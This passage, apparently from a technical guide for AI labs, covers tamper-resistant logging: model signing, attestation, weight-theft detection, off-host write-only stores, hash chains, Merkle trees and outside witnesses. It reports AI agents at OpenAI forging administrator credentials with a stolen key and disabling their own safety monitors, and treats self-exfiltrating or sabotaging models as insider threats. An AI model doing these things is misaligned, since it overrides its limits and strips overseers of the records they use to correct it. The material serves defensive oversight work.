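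*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for signing models. One signature covers the weights, configuration files and tokeniser together. Signing each file separately would let someone combine approved weights with an approved but outdated tokeniser. The signature is in a separate file, so labs do not have to repackage their models.

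Sigstore, an open-source signing project, links the signature to the job that produced the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training job obtain a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a log of signing events, where staff can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name. A lab with secret models can run a private version of this system, or keep its signing key in a hardware device, which *model-signing 1.1.1* also supports.

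A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed this exact list of files, but not that the weights are safe or that any machine loaded them. It is much weaker evidence if someone has stolen the key. The agents at OpenAI read the key that the package server used to sign access tokens, then used it to make their own administrator credentials. An agent that obtained a lab's model-signing key could similarly sign its own weights.

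A signed manifest is not yet enough to establish a model's lineage. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still planned to add details such as training data sources, model version and hardware.

### What remote attestation proves

Software on the machine writes the load record, so an intruder who controls the machine could load one set of weights and record the digest of another. With remote attestation, the hardware does part of the recording. When a chip starts, it computes digests of its firmware, the basic software that controls it, and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in. Another machine checks the signature and compares the digests with approved values. That machine also sends a new random number for the chip to include in each report, so an intruder cannot reuse an old report.

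*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for labs that need protection from the most capable states, requires this of the chips that run a lab's most sensitive models. It also requires these chips to run only signed code, and labs to check attestation continuously and keep a tamper-evident log of the checks. Investigators need that log because they can't determine from a chip what it was running months earlier.

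A signed report attesting only to the firmware would look the same for any model weights. To identify the model, the firmware must also check the program that loads the weights, and that program must add their digest to the report. Investigators then have to trust the firmware and the loading program, as well as the manufacturer and its keys. They also have to consider that someone may have exploited a flaw after the chip started and the correct digests were recorded.

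Another gap in current chips, which Thiergart and colleagues point out, is that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, so attestation is weaker evidence when an employee could have opened the server.

### Telling a load from a theft

Running a model and stealing it both require reading all of its weights. The two can look identical in the storage system's log, each appearing as an account, a file and a terabyte of data. Staff can tell them apart by matching every complete read to a load or an approved copy.

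Suppose the log of the weight store shows four complete reads of 7c1e. Three match the loads on infer-17, infer-18 and eval-04. The fourth came from dev-09 on Monday evening, when someone made a local copy that wasn't loaded until the next morning. That load shows one use of the copy, but not whether anyone had approved the copy or whether it also went elsewhere. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting datacentres and model weights, says that some copies of weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this is becoming less common.

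RAND sets out five security levels, and its requirements for access logs grow through the first four. At the first level, the log shows which account accessed the weights and when, but it would not show whether someone loaded the model or made a copy like the one on dev-09. At the second, the lab records every sensitive interaction, including changes to code or settings that affect security, in a store that does not allow edits. It also has to prevent copies that break its rules, or search for them regularly. At the third, which covers theft by employees, researchers can't make their own copies. The lab records each full copy, which several people, including a senior executive, have to approve.

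A thief could also take the weights in small amounts. If a function returns a single weight, RAND warns, it can be called repeatedly until it has returned them all. One limit RAND suggests is 1 GB of output a month for each approved researcher, with a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. Extracting a terabyte would then take one account 83 years, but 50 accounts together only 20 months. If the lab stores each weight in 16 bits and the thief keeps only four of those bits, which RAND thinks could preserve good performance, the time falls to five months. RAND recommends a large safety margin for such reasons. The log also has to let the lab add up output across accounts and months, because no single session would look suspicious.

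Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting how much data can leave the isolated network that holds the weights by capping the transfer rate in hardware. They also want the data sent to be accounted for, and operations on the weights to be authorised by two people, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian. Their draft is less specific about what an access log should contain, because it covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most others to existing standards. But they warn that a series of operations can leak data even if each one is authorised, so the log needs to preserve their order.

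None of these records would reveal the theft of a training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on such a method.

RAND's fourth level adds hardware protection for the monitoring logs, such as a link that carries data in only one direction. Without this protection, someone with enough access to copy the weights might also be able to delete the record of the copying.

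## Moving records off the machine: append-only stores and write-only collectors

Anyone who controls a machine can change the log files on it. Intruders are known to modify or delete local logs to avoid detection, according to *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (ASD's ACSC, 2024), a guide from Australia's cyber security centre and agencies in eight other countries. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents log to a simple text file that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. Linux can mark a file as append-only, but an intruder with full administrator rights can remove the mark.

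Local logs can also disappear without bad intent, for example when an agent told to free disk space deletes them. A lab therefore has to move each record off the machine before anyone has a reason or an opportunity to delete it.

### The path of one record

The executor writes an opening record before each tool call. For the deletion of `runs_old`, which started at 02:14:07.310, that record could reach a safe store before the command ran:

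| Time | Step | What this step prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07.288 | The executor, running outside the agent's container, writes the record and numbers it 8,103 | The agent changing the record as the executor writes it |
| 02:14:07.289 | The executor saves the record in a buffer on disk | A crash erasing a record that exists only in memory |
| 02:14:07.290 | The collector checks the store's identity and sends the record over an encrypted connection | An impostor accepting the record and throwing it away |
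| 02:14:07.305 | The store saves and locks the record, in an account with its own administrators | An administrator of the research machines deleting it |
| 02:14:07.308 | The store acknowledges the record by returning its digest, and the collector clears it from the buffer | The collector discarding a record that never arrived |

The store must acknowledge a record only after saving and locking it. If it acknowledged the record first and crashed before saving it, the record would be lost permanently, because the collector deletes its own copy once it receives the acknowledgement. If an acknowledgement gets lost on the way back, the collector sends the record again and the store keeps two copies with the same number. This does little harm because readers can ignore the duplicate.

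Sending records off the machine quickly doesn't help if they were false or incomplete from the start. The hash chain on aider's log missed all 28 omissions and fabrications that Dai and colleagues introduced, but Zhao and colleagues note that a log kept outside the harness exposed every one.

### What the collector's credential allows

The collector's credential is on the machine that an intruder may capture, so the lab should assume that an intruder will eventually use it. Each permission needs to be judged by what an intruder could do with it:

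| Operation | Allowed? | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a record | Yes | Send false records, or a flood of them |
| Read records | No | Take secrets from transcripts, or find out what the lab has noticed |
| List records | No | Learn which machines send records and which do not |
| Overwrite a record | No | Replace evidence with something harmless |
| Delete a record | No | Remove or hide evidence |
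| Change retention | No | Make new records deletable within a day, or lock junk in place for decades |

A collector can use the digest in the acknowledgement to check that a record arrived, without reading from the store. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, similarly requires that an agent's credentials never be enough to read the audit records.

In some stores, permission to add files also allows overwriting them. In Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, a program with permission to upload new files can also upload one under a name already in use, which by default replaces the old file. Some other services require delete permission to replace a file, so engineers need to check the rules of the service they use.

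In S3, versioning solves most of this problem by keeping the old file when a new one arrives under the same name. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains how a retention lock then prevents anyone from deleting a particular version before a set date. But an intruder can still mislead a careless reader. A request for the file by name returns the newest version, which may be the intruder's. If the intruder sends an ordinary delete request for a locked file, S3 reports success and places a delete marker on top, but it keeps the locked version. An investigator has to ask for all versions to see it.

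Unique names make such interference easy to spot. If every name contains the collector's identifier and a batch number, no name should have a second version or a delete marker, so the lab can set an alert for either.

The lab must also choose between two kinds of lock. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete locked files or shorten the lock. AWS's web console sends the override by default, so an administrator with this permission who clicks "delete" will delete the file. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten its lock, including the account owner. The only way to delete the file early is to close the whole account. Compliance mode is better for incident records, kept in an account that holds nothing else and that very few people can close. However, the lab then cannot remove a password or personal data that someone logged by mistake.

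A collector with permission to set retention can give each file it uploads its own retention period, which overrides the store's default lock. The lab should withhold this permission and also configure the store to reject periods outside a fixed range.

The lock has to outlast the time it takes to discover an incident, which can be up to 18 months according to ASD's ACSC. A 90-day lock on a record of the OpenAI agents' first stray file, from 20 April, would have expired on 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. Once staff suspect an incident, they can extend the locks on the relevant records or place a legal hold, which has no end date. An extension in compliance mode is safer if an employee might be involved, because nobody can undo it, while anyone with the right permission can lift a legal hold.

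### Choosing a store

A lab can send its records to write-once object storage such as a locked S3 bucket, to a separate log service that indexes them, or across a one-way network link to an isolated store.

| | Write-once object storage | Separate log service | One-way link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | No deletion before the lock expires, unless someone closes the account | Depends on the service's software and administrators | Hardware blocks any data from coming back |
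| Cost | Storage, plus a fee for each upload | Servers, and staff to run them | Link hardware, plus a separate store and staff |
| Delay | Usually seconds, because records arrive in batches | Often well under a second | Short, but with no acknowledgement |
| Main weakness | Slow to search | A flaw or a dishonest administrator can expose every record | The receiver cannot ask for lost data |

S3 enforces its locks in software, so the lab has to trust Amazon to run that software correctly. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures, includes a stricter option, which is to use storage media that can be written only once, such as recordable discs. Tapes with write-protection switches do not qualify, because someone can move the switch back. Discs are too small for a lab's transcripts, but they could hold a daily list of digests.

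One-way links, or data diodes, are mostly used in nuclear power plants and government networks that handle classified information. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) explains that a firewall cannot do the same job because an intruder who exploits a flaw in it can change its rules. A diode has no physical path for data to return. Commercial models can cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten built one from fibre-optic parts that cost about $70, with tape over the receiver's transmitting port.

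The software is the difficult part because the receiver cannot signal the sender to resend missing data. In Story and den Besten's tests, 99.99% of the losses happened because the receiving program could not keep up. Netcat, a common transfer program, completed only 93.89% of its transfers. They found reliable settings for two other programs, and sending everything more than once also helps. A lab that uses a diode should keep the buffer for a fixed time, such as a week, so staff can carry a missing batch across by hand.

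A diode that points towards the log store protects the store's secrets better than its integrity. Nothing can leak back through the diode, but an intruder can still send a record designed to exploit a flaw in the receiving program. The intruder would have to do this without seeing any response, which makes the attack much harder.

For most records, a lab would do best to combine a log service with locked storage. The service lets staff search records quickly and copies each batch into storage that its own administrators cannot alter. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for approving agents' actions from a separate machine, has a lighter version of this. It keeps a chained log off-host and lets operators save the latest digest in a locked store, so that they could detect a rewrite of the whole log. A data diode makes more sense for a small set of very sensitive records, such as the access log for model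 weights.

### The exposure window

Waiting for an acknowledgement before every action is practical for tool calls, because 20 milliseconds is a small delay for an agent that takes seconds to generate each call. It isn't practical for process events. If a machine produced 5,000 of them a second and waited 20 milliseconds for each, it would need 100 seconds to record one second of activity. Collectors therefore send these events in batches, for example every five seconds.

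Suppose a collector sends batches at 10:00:00 and 10:00:05, and the store acknowledges each one a tenth of a second later. An intruder takes full control of the machine at 10:00:09:

| When the machine made the record | Where it is at 10:00:09 | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00:05 | In the store | Nothing |
| 10:00:05 to 10:00:09 | In the buffer | Delete or change it |
| After 10:00:09 | Nowhere yet | Suppress or falsify it |

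The intruder can suppress four seconds of past records here, and slightly more than five in the worst case. If intruders arrive at random moments, the average is about two and a half seconds.

Those few seconds matter because they probably contain the break-in. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) calls the delay between an event and its logging the tamper window, and describes attacks that alter records still waiting in a queue. Some systems close the window by using special hardware and making the machine wait until it has stored each record, but this is slow under heavy load. A less demanding improvement is to send the most revealing events immediately, such as a gain in privileges or a new administrator account. This shortens the window but doesn't close it, because an attack can be over before a collector running in the background has sent anything.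 Investigators may then have to rely on records from another machine, such as the network gateway, for those seconds.

A lab can also shorten the interval between batches, but this increases the number of uploads. With a five-second interval, each machine makes 17,280 uploads a day, and with a one-second interval it makes 86,400. Across 1,000 machines, going from five seconds to one raises the total from about 17 million uploads a day to about 86 million.

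Records normally wait on the machine no longer than the interval in the settings, but they wait longer when the store is unreachable. After a ten-minute outage, the buffer holds ten minutes of records that an intruder on the machine could alter or delete. An intruder could cause the outage deliberately by overloading the store before taking over a machine. The lab should therefore measure the age of the oldest unacknowledged record on each machine and alert staff when it exceeds, say, 30 seconds.

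### Noticing missing records

If a store contains no records of a problem, the records may have failed to arrive. Sequence numbers reveal losses in the middle of a stream, such as records 8,103 and 8,104 when 8,102 and 8,105 arrive without them. The verification tool in *aiAuthZ* reports these gaps separately from altered entries. The program that creates each record has to assign its number, because if the collector did so, a record lost on its way to the collector would leave no gap.

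If the stream stops altogether, no later number arrives to reveal the gap. Collectors can guard against this by sending a heartbeat, a short record with the last number issued, every 30 seconds even when nothing has happened. If three heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the machine, the network or the collector has stopped working.

Heartbeats can continue while the collector receives no records, for example because someone has turned off logging in the executor. Planted test records catch this. A scheduled job has an ordinary test session read a marked file, then checks that the full record of the call reaches the store within a minute. The test has to start with a real tool call, since a message sent directly to the collector would bypass the executor's logging, which is the part most likely to be switched off.

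| Check | What it reveals well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | A few lost records | A stream that has stopped |
| Heartbeats | A dead collector or connection | A source that has stopped producing records |
| Planted test records | A source that is switched off or drops fields | Occasional losses |
| List of machines that should report | A machine that never sent anything | A machine missing from the list |

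Each check can catch failures that the other misses. If a fault drops 1% of records, hourly test records have only about a 21% chance of revealing it within a day, but a gap in the sequence numbers reveals the first loss as soon as the next record arrives. If logging is switched off completely, the sequence numbers show no gap, but the next test reveals the failure.

None of these checks will reliably catch a careful intruder with full control of the machine. The intruder can leave out selected actions, number the remaining records without gaps, keep the heartbeats going and let the test records through. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it. Only a record from a system the intruder does not control can expose the missing actions. For example, a gateway log may show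 a connection that is missing from the machine's own log.

### When the path fails

A collector that cannot reach the store keeps adding to its buffer until the disk is full. Many systems then overwrite their oldest records, which may be the ones from the start of an incident. A machine that produces one megabyte of records a second needs 86.4 GB of buffer to cover a day's outage. With a 100 GB buffer and a warning at 80%, staff have about five and a half hours after the warning to fix the problem before the buffer fills. If the collector has to discard something, it should discard routine events first and tool calls only after those, and send a record of how many it discarded and from what period.

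An intruder can fill the buffer much faster. At 50 megabytes a second, the remaining 20 GB would last less than seven minutes. Flooding can also overwhelm the logging software before the disk is full. In stress tests by Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, existing systems lost between 31% and 98% of their records, while their own system, Nitro, lost almost none. The test loads were deliberately extreme, but a runaway agent can produce such a load by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes research on audit logs for focusing more on making them immutable than on whether they stay complete under real load.

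The remedy for log flooding is to slow down the work that produces the records. NIST includes an option to delay or reject network traffic when there is too much to log. An executor can do the same with tool calls. It can also give each session its own share of the buffer, so that one session with many records cannot use up the space the others need.

A thief who steals a collector's credential can add forged records from elsewhere. The store can limit the damage by giving each collector its own short-lived credential, valid only from its machine's address and only for record names that start with its identifier. The store should also label each record with the credential used and the arrival time, since the thief controls everything else in the record. If the real collector is still running, both will probably send records with the same number but different contents, and the conflict will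 reveal the theft. Staff should then mark every record sent with that credential since the likely time of the theft as doubtful, but not delete any, because some are genuine.

Separate accounts offer little protection if one person administers both. NIST warns that administrators who are subject to an audit may obstruct it or modify the records, and suggests restricting control of logging to a subset of them. It also suggests requiring two people to approve the deletion or movement of records, and rotating this duty to make collusion harder. The overlap is sometimes hard to see. If the research and log accounts share a login system, whoever administers it can reset a log administrator's password and sign in as them. A deployment tool that can change settings in both accounts creates the same weakness.

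Agents with administrator rights count as administrators too. Thiergart and colleagues class models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as insider threats, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to such models. Until it does, it would help if agents that work on research systems had no credential for the log account, even for routine maintenance.

A configuration change is the least noticeable way for logging to fail. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes OpenAI's October report that agents had disabled or weakened its monitoring during internal coding work. Copying a settings file from another project can turn logging off, so a lab should keep these settings where the agents and engineers who use the machine cannot edit them. The platform can also refuse to start a container unless its collector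 has sent a first heartbeat. ASD's ACSC recommends watching for changes to logging software and unexpected clearing of logs, though either can have an innocent explanation.

### Filling in the general standards

NIST's catalogue covers most of these measures but leaves the numbers blank for each organisation to fill in. The values below are suggestions for a lab that runs agents with access to its own infrastructure:

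| NIST's requirement or option | What a lab might choose |
|---|---|
| Alert named staff when logging fails | The on-call security engineer, within one minute |
| Warn when log storage reaches a set percentage | 80% of any machine's buffer or of the central store |
| Copy records to a physically separate system at a set frequency | Tool calls before they run, other events every five seconds |
| Require two people to approve deletion or movement | All transcripts, tool-call records and load records |
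| Give some administrators read-only access | Everyone who investigates incidents |
| Store records on a different operating system | The central store, so that one flaw does not expose both sides |

A record can meet the standard and still not be useful. NIST requires each record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. A record of the `runs_old` deletion could do all of this without including the model's weights or input. More specific guidance is old or unfinished. NIST's *Log Management* page lists a 2006 guide as final and its 2023 revision as a draft, and both predate the widespread use of agents.

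### Whether work should stop when logging fails

NIST requires an alert when logging fails, but the organisation decides what else to do. It may shut the system down, overwrite the oldest records, stop producing records or do nothing further. A stricter option calls for a full or partial shutdown, or reduced operation, unless the organisation has another way to log.

If work continues when logging fails, anyone who can break the logging can then act without being recorded. But a rule that always stops work would let the same person halt the lab. Ordinary faults are also likely to be much more common than attacks, and engineers would be tempted to disable the rule after a few needless stoppages.

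The right choice depends on what is running. Pausing an agent is cheap, because the harness can hold its next tool call and continue later from the same input. Stopping a large training run is expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $20,000 an hour, and a model that has no tools can do little harm in that time. A reasonable policy might look like this:

| Activity | When records stop reaching the store |
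|---|---|
| Agents with internet access or administrator rights | Hold the next tool call immediately |
| Agents in sealed containers | Continue for up to five minutes, then pause |
| Training without tools | Continue while the buffer has room |
| Responders containing an incident | Continue, with a second person keeping notes |

The limit for sealed containers must be short, because OpenAI and Anthropic both found in July that containers they had believed to be sealed were not. The exception for responders resembles NIST's exception to two-person approval for cases where public safety depends on an immediate response.

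A backup store makes stoppages rarer. NIST accepts that a backup may record only part of what the main system does, since it is needed only until staff repair the fault. For a lab, the part to keep would be tool calls and permission changes, which take up far less space than full transcripts.

The executor is the best place to enforce a pause. If it runs a tool call only after the store has acknowledged the opening record, a logging failure holds the call automatically, and the agent cannot bypass the rule by arguing. Programs that the agent has already started in the background will keep running, so the container platform has to freeze the container as well.

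## Proving that records have not been changed

A locked, off-host store keeps most people from altering records, but investigators still have to trust whoever runs the store, and records can be altered before they reach it. Cryptographic checks let investigators test for themselves whether a log has changed since the software wrote it.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record's digest also covers the digest before it:

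hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its digest, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose the disk-clearing session produced the four records below. The digests are invented and cut to four characters. Someone later edits the second record so that it names a harmless directory, `tmp`.

| i | Record | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
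|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List directories by size | 5a0c | 5a0c |
| 2 | Delete `runs_old` (edited to `tmp`) | e91f | 27b3 |
| 3 | Run the evaluation | 40d8 | c6a2 |
| 4 | Send the final message | b77e | 1d95 |

Checking fails at record 2, where the edited text gives 27b3 but the log contains e91f. Records 3 and 4 also fail, because each digest depends on the one before. If the checker instead computes record 3 from the stored e91f, it gets 40d8, which matches the log, so only record 2 has changed.

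If the attacker replaces e91f with 27b3, record 2 passes and record 3 fails instead. Replacing all three digests with those in the last column removes every mismatch. The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* takes about 48 microseconds to write and chain a record, so an attacker with similar software could rebuild a chain of a million records in under a minute.

A hash chain is therefore only as safe as its latest digest. If the lab has kept the original digest, b77e, somewhere the attacker can't reach, a rewritten chain that ends in 1d95 will not match it. The lab can also sign the latest digest with a private key, but the signature adds no protection if the key is on the captured machine, because the attacker can use it to sign 1d95.

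Chains can also raise false alarms. Software can often store the same record in several ways, such as with its fields in a different order, and each version has a different digest. To prevent this, Sharif's format and *Agent Flight Recorder* both prescribe one exact way to write a record before computing its digest. Deleting a record for a legitimate reason also breaks the chain.

### Keys that the machine erases

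Bellare and Yee (2001), in a paper that first appeared in 1998, and Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with the problem of the captured key by changing the key as the log grows. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine shares a starting key, A₁, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record, it uses the current key to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody can produce without the key. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

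tagᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ), then Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)

Anyone with A₃ can compute A₄, but the hash function can't be reversed to get A₃ from A₄. An intruder who takes over the machine after record 3 finds only A₄, so they can write a false record 4 but can't produce valid tags for altered versions of records 1 to 3. Keys with this property are called forward-secure. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

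Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted store does not need their scheme, because it can send each record there. A lab's machines usually have such a connection. Forward-secure keys are still useful for protecting records waiting in a collector's buffer, which normally cover a few seconds but cover much longer periods when the store is unreachable. An intruder could still delete those records but could not rewrite them without being detected.

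The scheme works only if the machine erases its old keys, but a backup or memory snapshot may preserve them. At OpenAI, the system sometimes reset agents' containers to an earlier state, and a key stored in such a container would have come back too. The key therefore has to be stored outside anything the platform resets.

Investigators also have to check every tag, not just the latest. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes an attack that a check of only the latest tag would miss. An intruder who holds A₄ alters record 2, recomputes the chain from there, and gives record 4, the latest, a valid tag. The tags on records 2 and 3 no longer match, but until someone checks them, the altered log may mislead its readers.

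The trusted machine's administrators can compute all the keys, so they could forge the whole log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that investigators can check the records without being able to create them.

### Cutting off the end of a log

An intruder may be able to hide activity by deleting the latest records, which are usually the most incriminating, without altering the rest. This is called a truncation attack. If an intruder deletes records 3 and 4 from the example, records 1 and 2 still have valid digests and tags, so the log looks as if the session stopped after record 2.

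One remedy, used in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, is for the machine to end each log with a closing record and then erase the key. An intruder can't close the log early after record 2, because the closing record would need A₃. But a missing closing record does not prove that someone cut the log short, because the log may still be open or the machine may have crashed.

Ma and Tsudik combine the tags of all the records into one and erase the individual tags. A simple way to do this is XOR (written ⊕), which mixes two values so that anyone who has one of them can recover the other. After four records, the machine holds

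T = tag₁ ⊕ tag₂ ⊕ tag₃ ⊕ tag₄

To pass off the first two records as the whole log, the intruder needs tag₁ ⊕ tag₂. To get it from T, the intruder would have to remove tag₃ and tag₄, but the machine has erased those tags and the keys that produced them.

However, a single combined tag shows that something has changed but not where. Saving copies of the tag periodically would narrow down the location, but an intruder could then delete the latest records and restore the older tag that matches what is left. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues show that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, has this weakness because it stores its tags unencrypted. Their own system, Nitro, encrypts the saved copies with values that it then erases. An auditor recomputes the encrypted tags and compares them with the saved ones. The records up to the last match are intact.

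A lab with a working connection can get much of this protection more simply by adding the latest digest to its collectors' heartbeats, which already contain the latest record number. If the collectors send a heartbeat every 30 seconds, an intruder could hide the loss of at most the last 30 seconds of records. None of these methods stops someone from deleting the entire log, and the lab can recover the deleted records only if it has a copy elsewhere.

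### Finding one record among a billion

Checking one record in a hash chain requires recomputing every digest from that record to the latest trusted one. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that a chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million. Their method needs about 3 KB.

It uses a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until only one is left. For eight records, with L1 as the digest of record 1, H12 as the digest of L1 and L2 together, and so on, the tree looks like this:

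```
                        root
             H1234               H5678
          H12     H34         H56     H78
         L1 L2   L3 L4       L5 L6   L7 L8
```

The digest at the top is the root, which transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* calls the tree head hash. A change to any record changes every digest above it, including the root.

Suppose an investigator has record 3 and a root from a source they trust. To show that the record is in the log, the log server supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of L4, H12 and H5678. The investigator then:

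1. computes L3 from the record;
2. combines L3 with L4 to get H34;
3. combines H12 with H34 to get H1234;
4. combines H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the root.

If they match, the log contains record 3 exactly as the investigator has it. The proof contains three digests, or 96 bytes at 32 bytes each, and doesn't reveal the contents of the other records. Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by one digest. Starting from one record, thirty doublings give about 1.07 billion, so a proof for a log of a billion records needs 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

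Crosby and Wallach put a 0 in front of each record before hashing it, and a 1 in front of each pair of digests. Without these prefixes, someone could present two joined digests from the middle of the tree as a record.

Their prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent records, which were still in memory. For records spread across the whole log, it had to read from disk and generated only 32 a second. Investigators will often want old records, but even the slower rate would yield proofs for more than 100,000 records in an hour.

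### Comparing today's log with yesterday's

An inclusion proof links a record to one root. If a lab altered an old record, it could rebuild the tree and publish a new root, and every proof against that root would pass. An auditor who kept an earlier root can catch this by asking for a consistency proof, which shows that the new log begins with all the old records, unchanged and in the same order.

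Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six records, and the log now has eight. The server supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The auditor combines H1234 with H56, which should give the old root. They then combine H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H1234 with H5678, which should give the new root. If someone had edited record 2 in the meantime, the new tree would have a different H1234, and no set of three digests would produce both roots.

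These proofs are also small. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, they took between 1,200 and 2,500 bytes, even for roots two million events apart.

Saved roots also help to date records. If an auditor received the six-record root at 14:00 and the eight-record root at 15:00, records 7 and 8 were added after the first root was computed but no later than 15:00. This holds even if the logging machine's clock is wrong. The roots narrow down when the records were added, but not when the events took place.

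Consistency proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log's operator can tamper freely with records under a root if it knows nobody will check that root. The auditor can check just a sample of roots, as long as the operator can't predict which ones will be chosen. Checking a random 5% of roots would probably miss a single bad root, but if there were 50 bad roots, it would have a 92% chance of catching at least one.

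### Outside witnesses

A dishonest lab could keep two logs, one with the deletion of `runs_old` and one without, and show them to different investigators. Each log would have its own roots, and all the proofs within it would pass. The investigators would discover this only by comparing the roots they were given.

A witness is an outside organisation that does this comparison routinely. The lab sends it each new root, with a consistency proof from the previous one. The witness checks the proof, signs the new root and keeps a copy, and investigators accept only roots with its signature. Once the witness has signed a root for the log that records the deletion, the lab can't get it to sign one for a version that leaves the deletion out. The witness learns how fast the log is growing but sees none of the records.

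The lab could persuade or deceive a witness, so it is safer to have several. The protection depends on how many signatures investigators require. If they accept any two out of three, one dishonest witness lets the lab show two versions of the log, because that witness can sign both while each honest witness sees only one. If they require three out of four, at least two witnesses have to be dishonest. Requiring every signature is safest, but one offline witness then delays the whole log.

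A similar system is already well established for the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs that let anyone check which certificates an authority has issued, and check the logs themselves. Crosby and Wallach suggest that the people who receive roots pass them to several auditors, or that the operator publish each root where everyone will see the same one, such as in a newspaper.

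A lab can start with its own machines. Schneier and Kelsey describe how two machines can regularly record each other's latest chain digest in their logs. An intruder who captures one machine then can't rewrite its history without contradicting the other machine's log. This takes few resources, but it offers little protection against an administrator who controls both machines, or against the lab itself.

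Even with honest witnesses, the lab can change anything it has added since the last signed root. If witnesses sign once an hour, a lab that discovers an incident within minutes could still edit the first records of it.

### What the protection costs

*Agent Flight Recorder*, from September 2026, combines most of these methods. Its prototype chains each record, builds a Merkle tree from every 100 records, and combines the tree's root with the previous result, so that a missing batch leaves a visible break. It then publishes the combined value on a public ledger, where it serves the same purpose as a root held by a witness. The paper reports tests on 10,000 simulated agent actions, with one layer added at a time. The tests for each kind of tampering covered ten positions in the log:

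| Layers | Median time per record | Size per record | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reordering detected | Second version of the log detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 μs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fuller records, no protection | 6.0 μs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain added | 48.2 μs | 477 bytes | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle trees added | 48.8 μs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
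| Public ledger added | 47.6 μs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The protection adds about 42 microseconds and 36 bytes to each of the fuller records, which is negligible for tool calls. The paper describes the full system as adding 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, but its table shows that these are totals. The slowest 1% of records took about 30 milliseconds, because after every 100th record the software builds a tree and signs a transaction for the ledger. A finished product could do this work in the background.

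The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last record, where no later digest existed to expose them. The Merkle tree caught these because the software had already completed that record's batch. The test slightly overstates the tree's performance, since 10,000 records divide evenly into batches of 100 and every batch was full. On a running machine, up to 99 records may be waiting for their batch to fill. According to the paper, detecting a truncated log after a break-in also requires an off-host copy. The perfect scores mainly confirm that the software computes and compares digests correctly, and they don't show how well it would resist an attacker who knew how it worked.

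Nitro protects more detailed records, the process events that a machine produces too quickly to send one at a time. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and monitors 68 kinds of request that programs make to the kernel, such as to open a file or start another program. It computes each record's tag during the request, before the record enters a queue where an intruder could change it. By the time an attacker gains full control, Nitro has already erased the keys for the records of that attack.

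Much of its speed comes from giving each processor core its own key and combined tag, so that cores don't have to wait for each other. Its records are also compact, averaging 24 bytes in a simulated mail server, compared with 850 for standard Linux logging. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues report that it performs 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better in ordinary work such as web browsing. Engineers can install it without rebuilding the kernel, which earlier tamper-evident systems required.

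The team also staged two attacks, 20 times each. Nitro revealed the tampering every time, and the auditor could pick out the unaltered records. For these tests, though, Nitro saved an encrypted tag after every record. In normal use it saves them only occasionally, so an auditor would know less precisely where the intact part of the log ends.

Lost records complicate the check, and even Nitro lost up to about 2% of its records in the stress tests. If the system computes a record's tag and then loses the record, the check should fail just as it would if an intruder had deleted it. Investigators would need a reliable count of lost records to tell an overloaded machine from an attacked one. A faster variant, Nitro-R, drops repeated entries before computing the tags, so the check can't reveal what Nitro-R has dropped. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues recommend the ordinary version where integrity matters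 more than storage.

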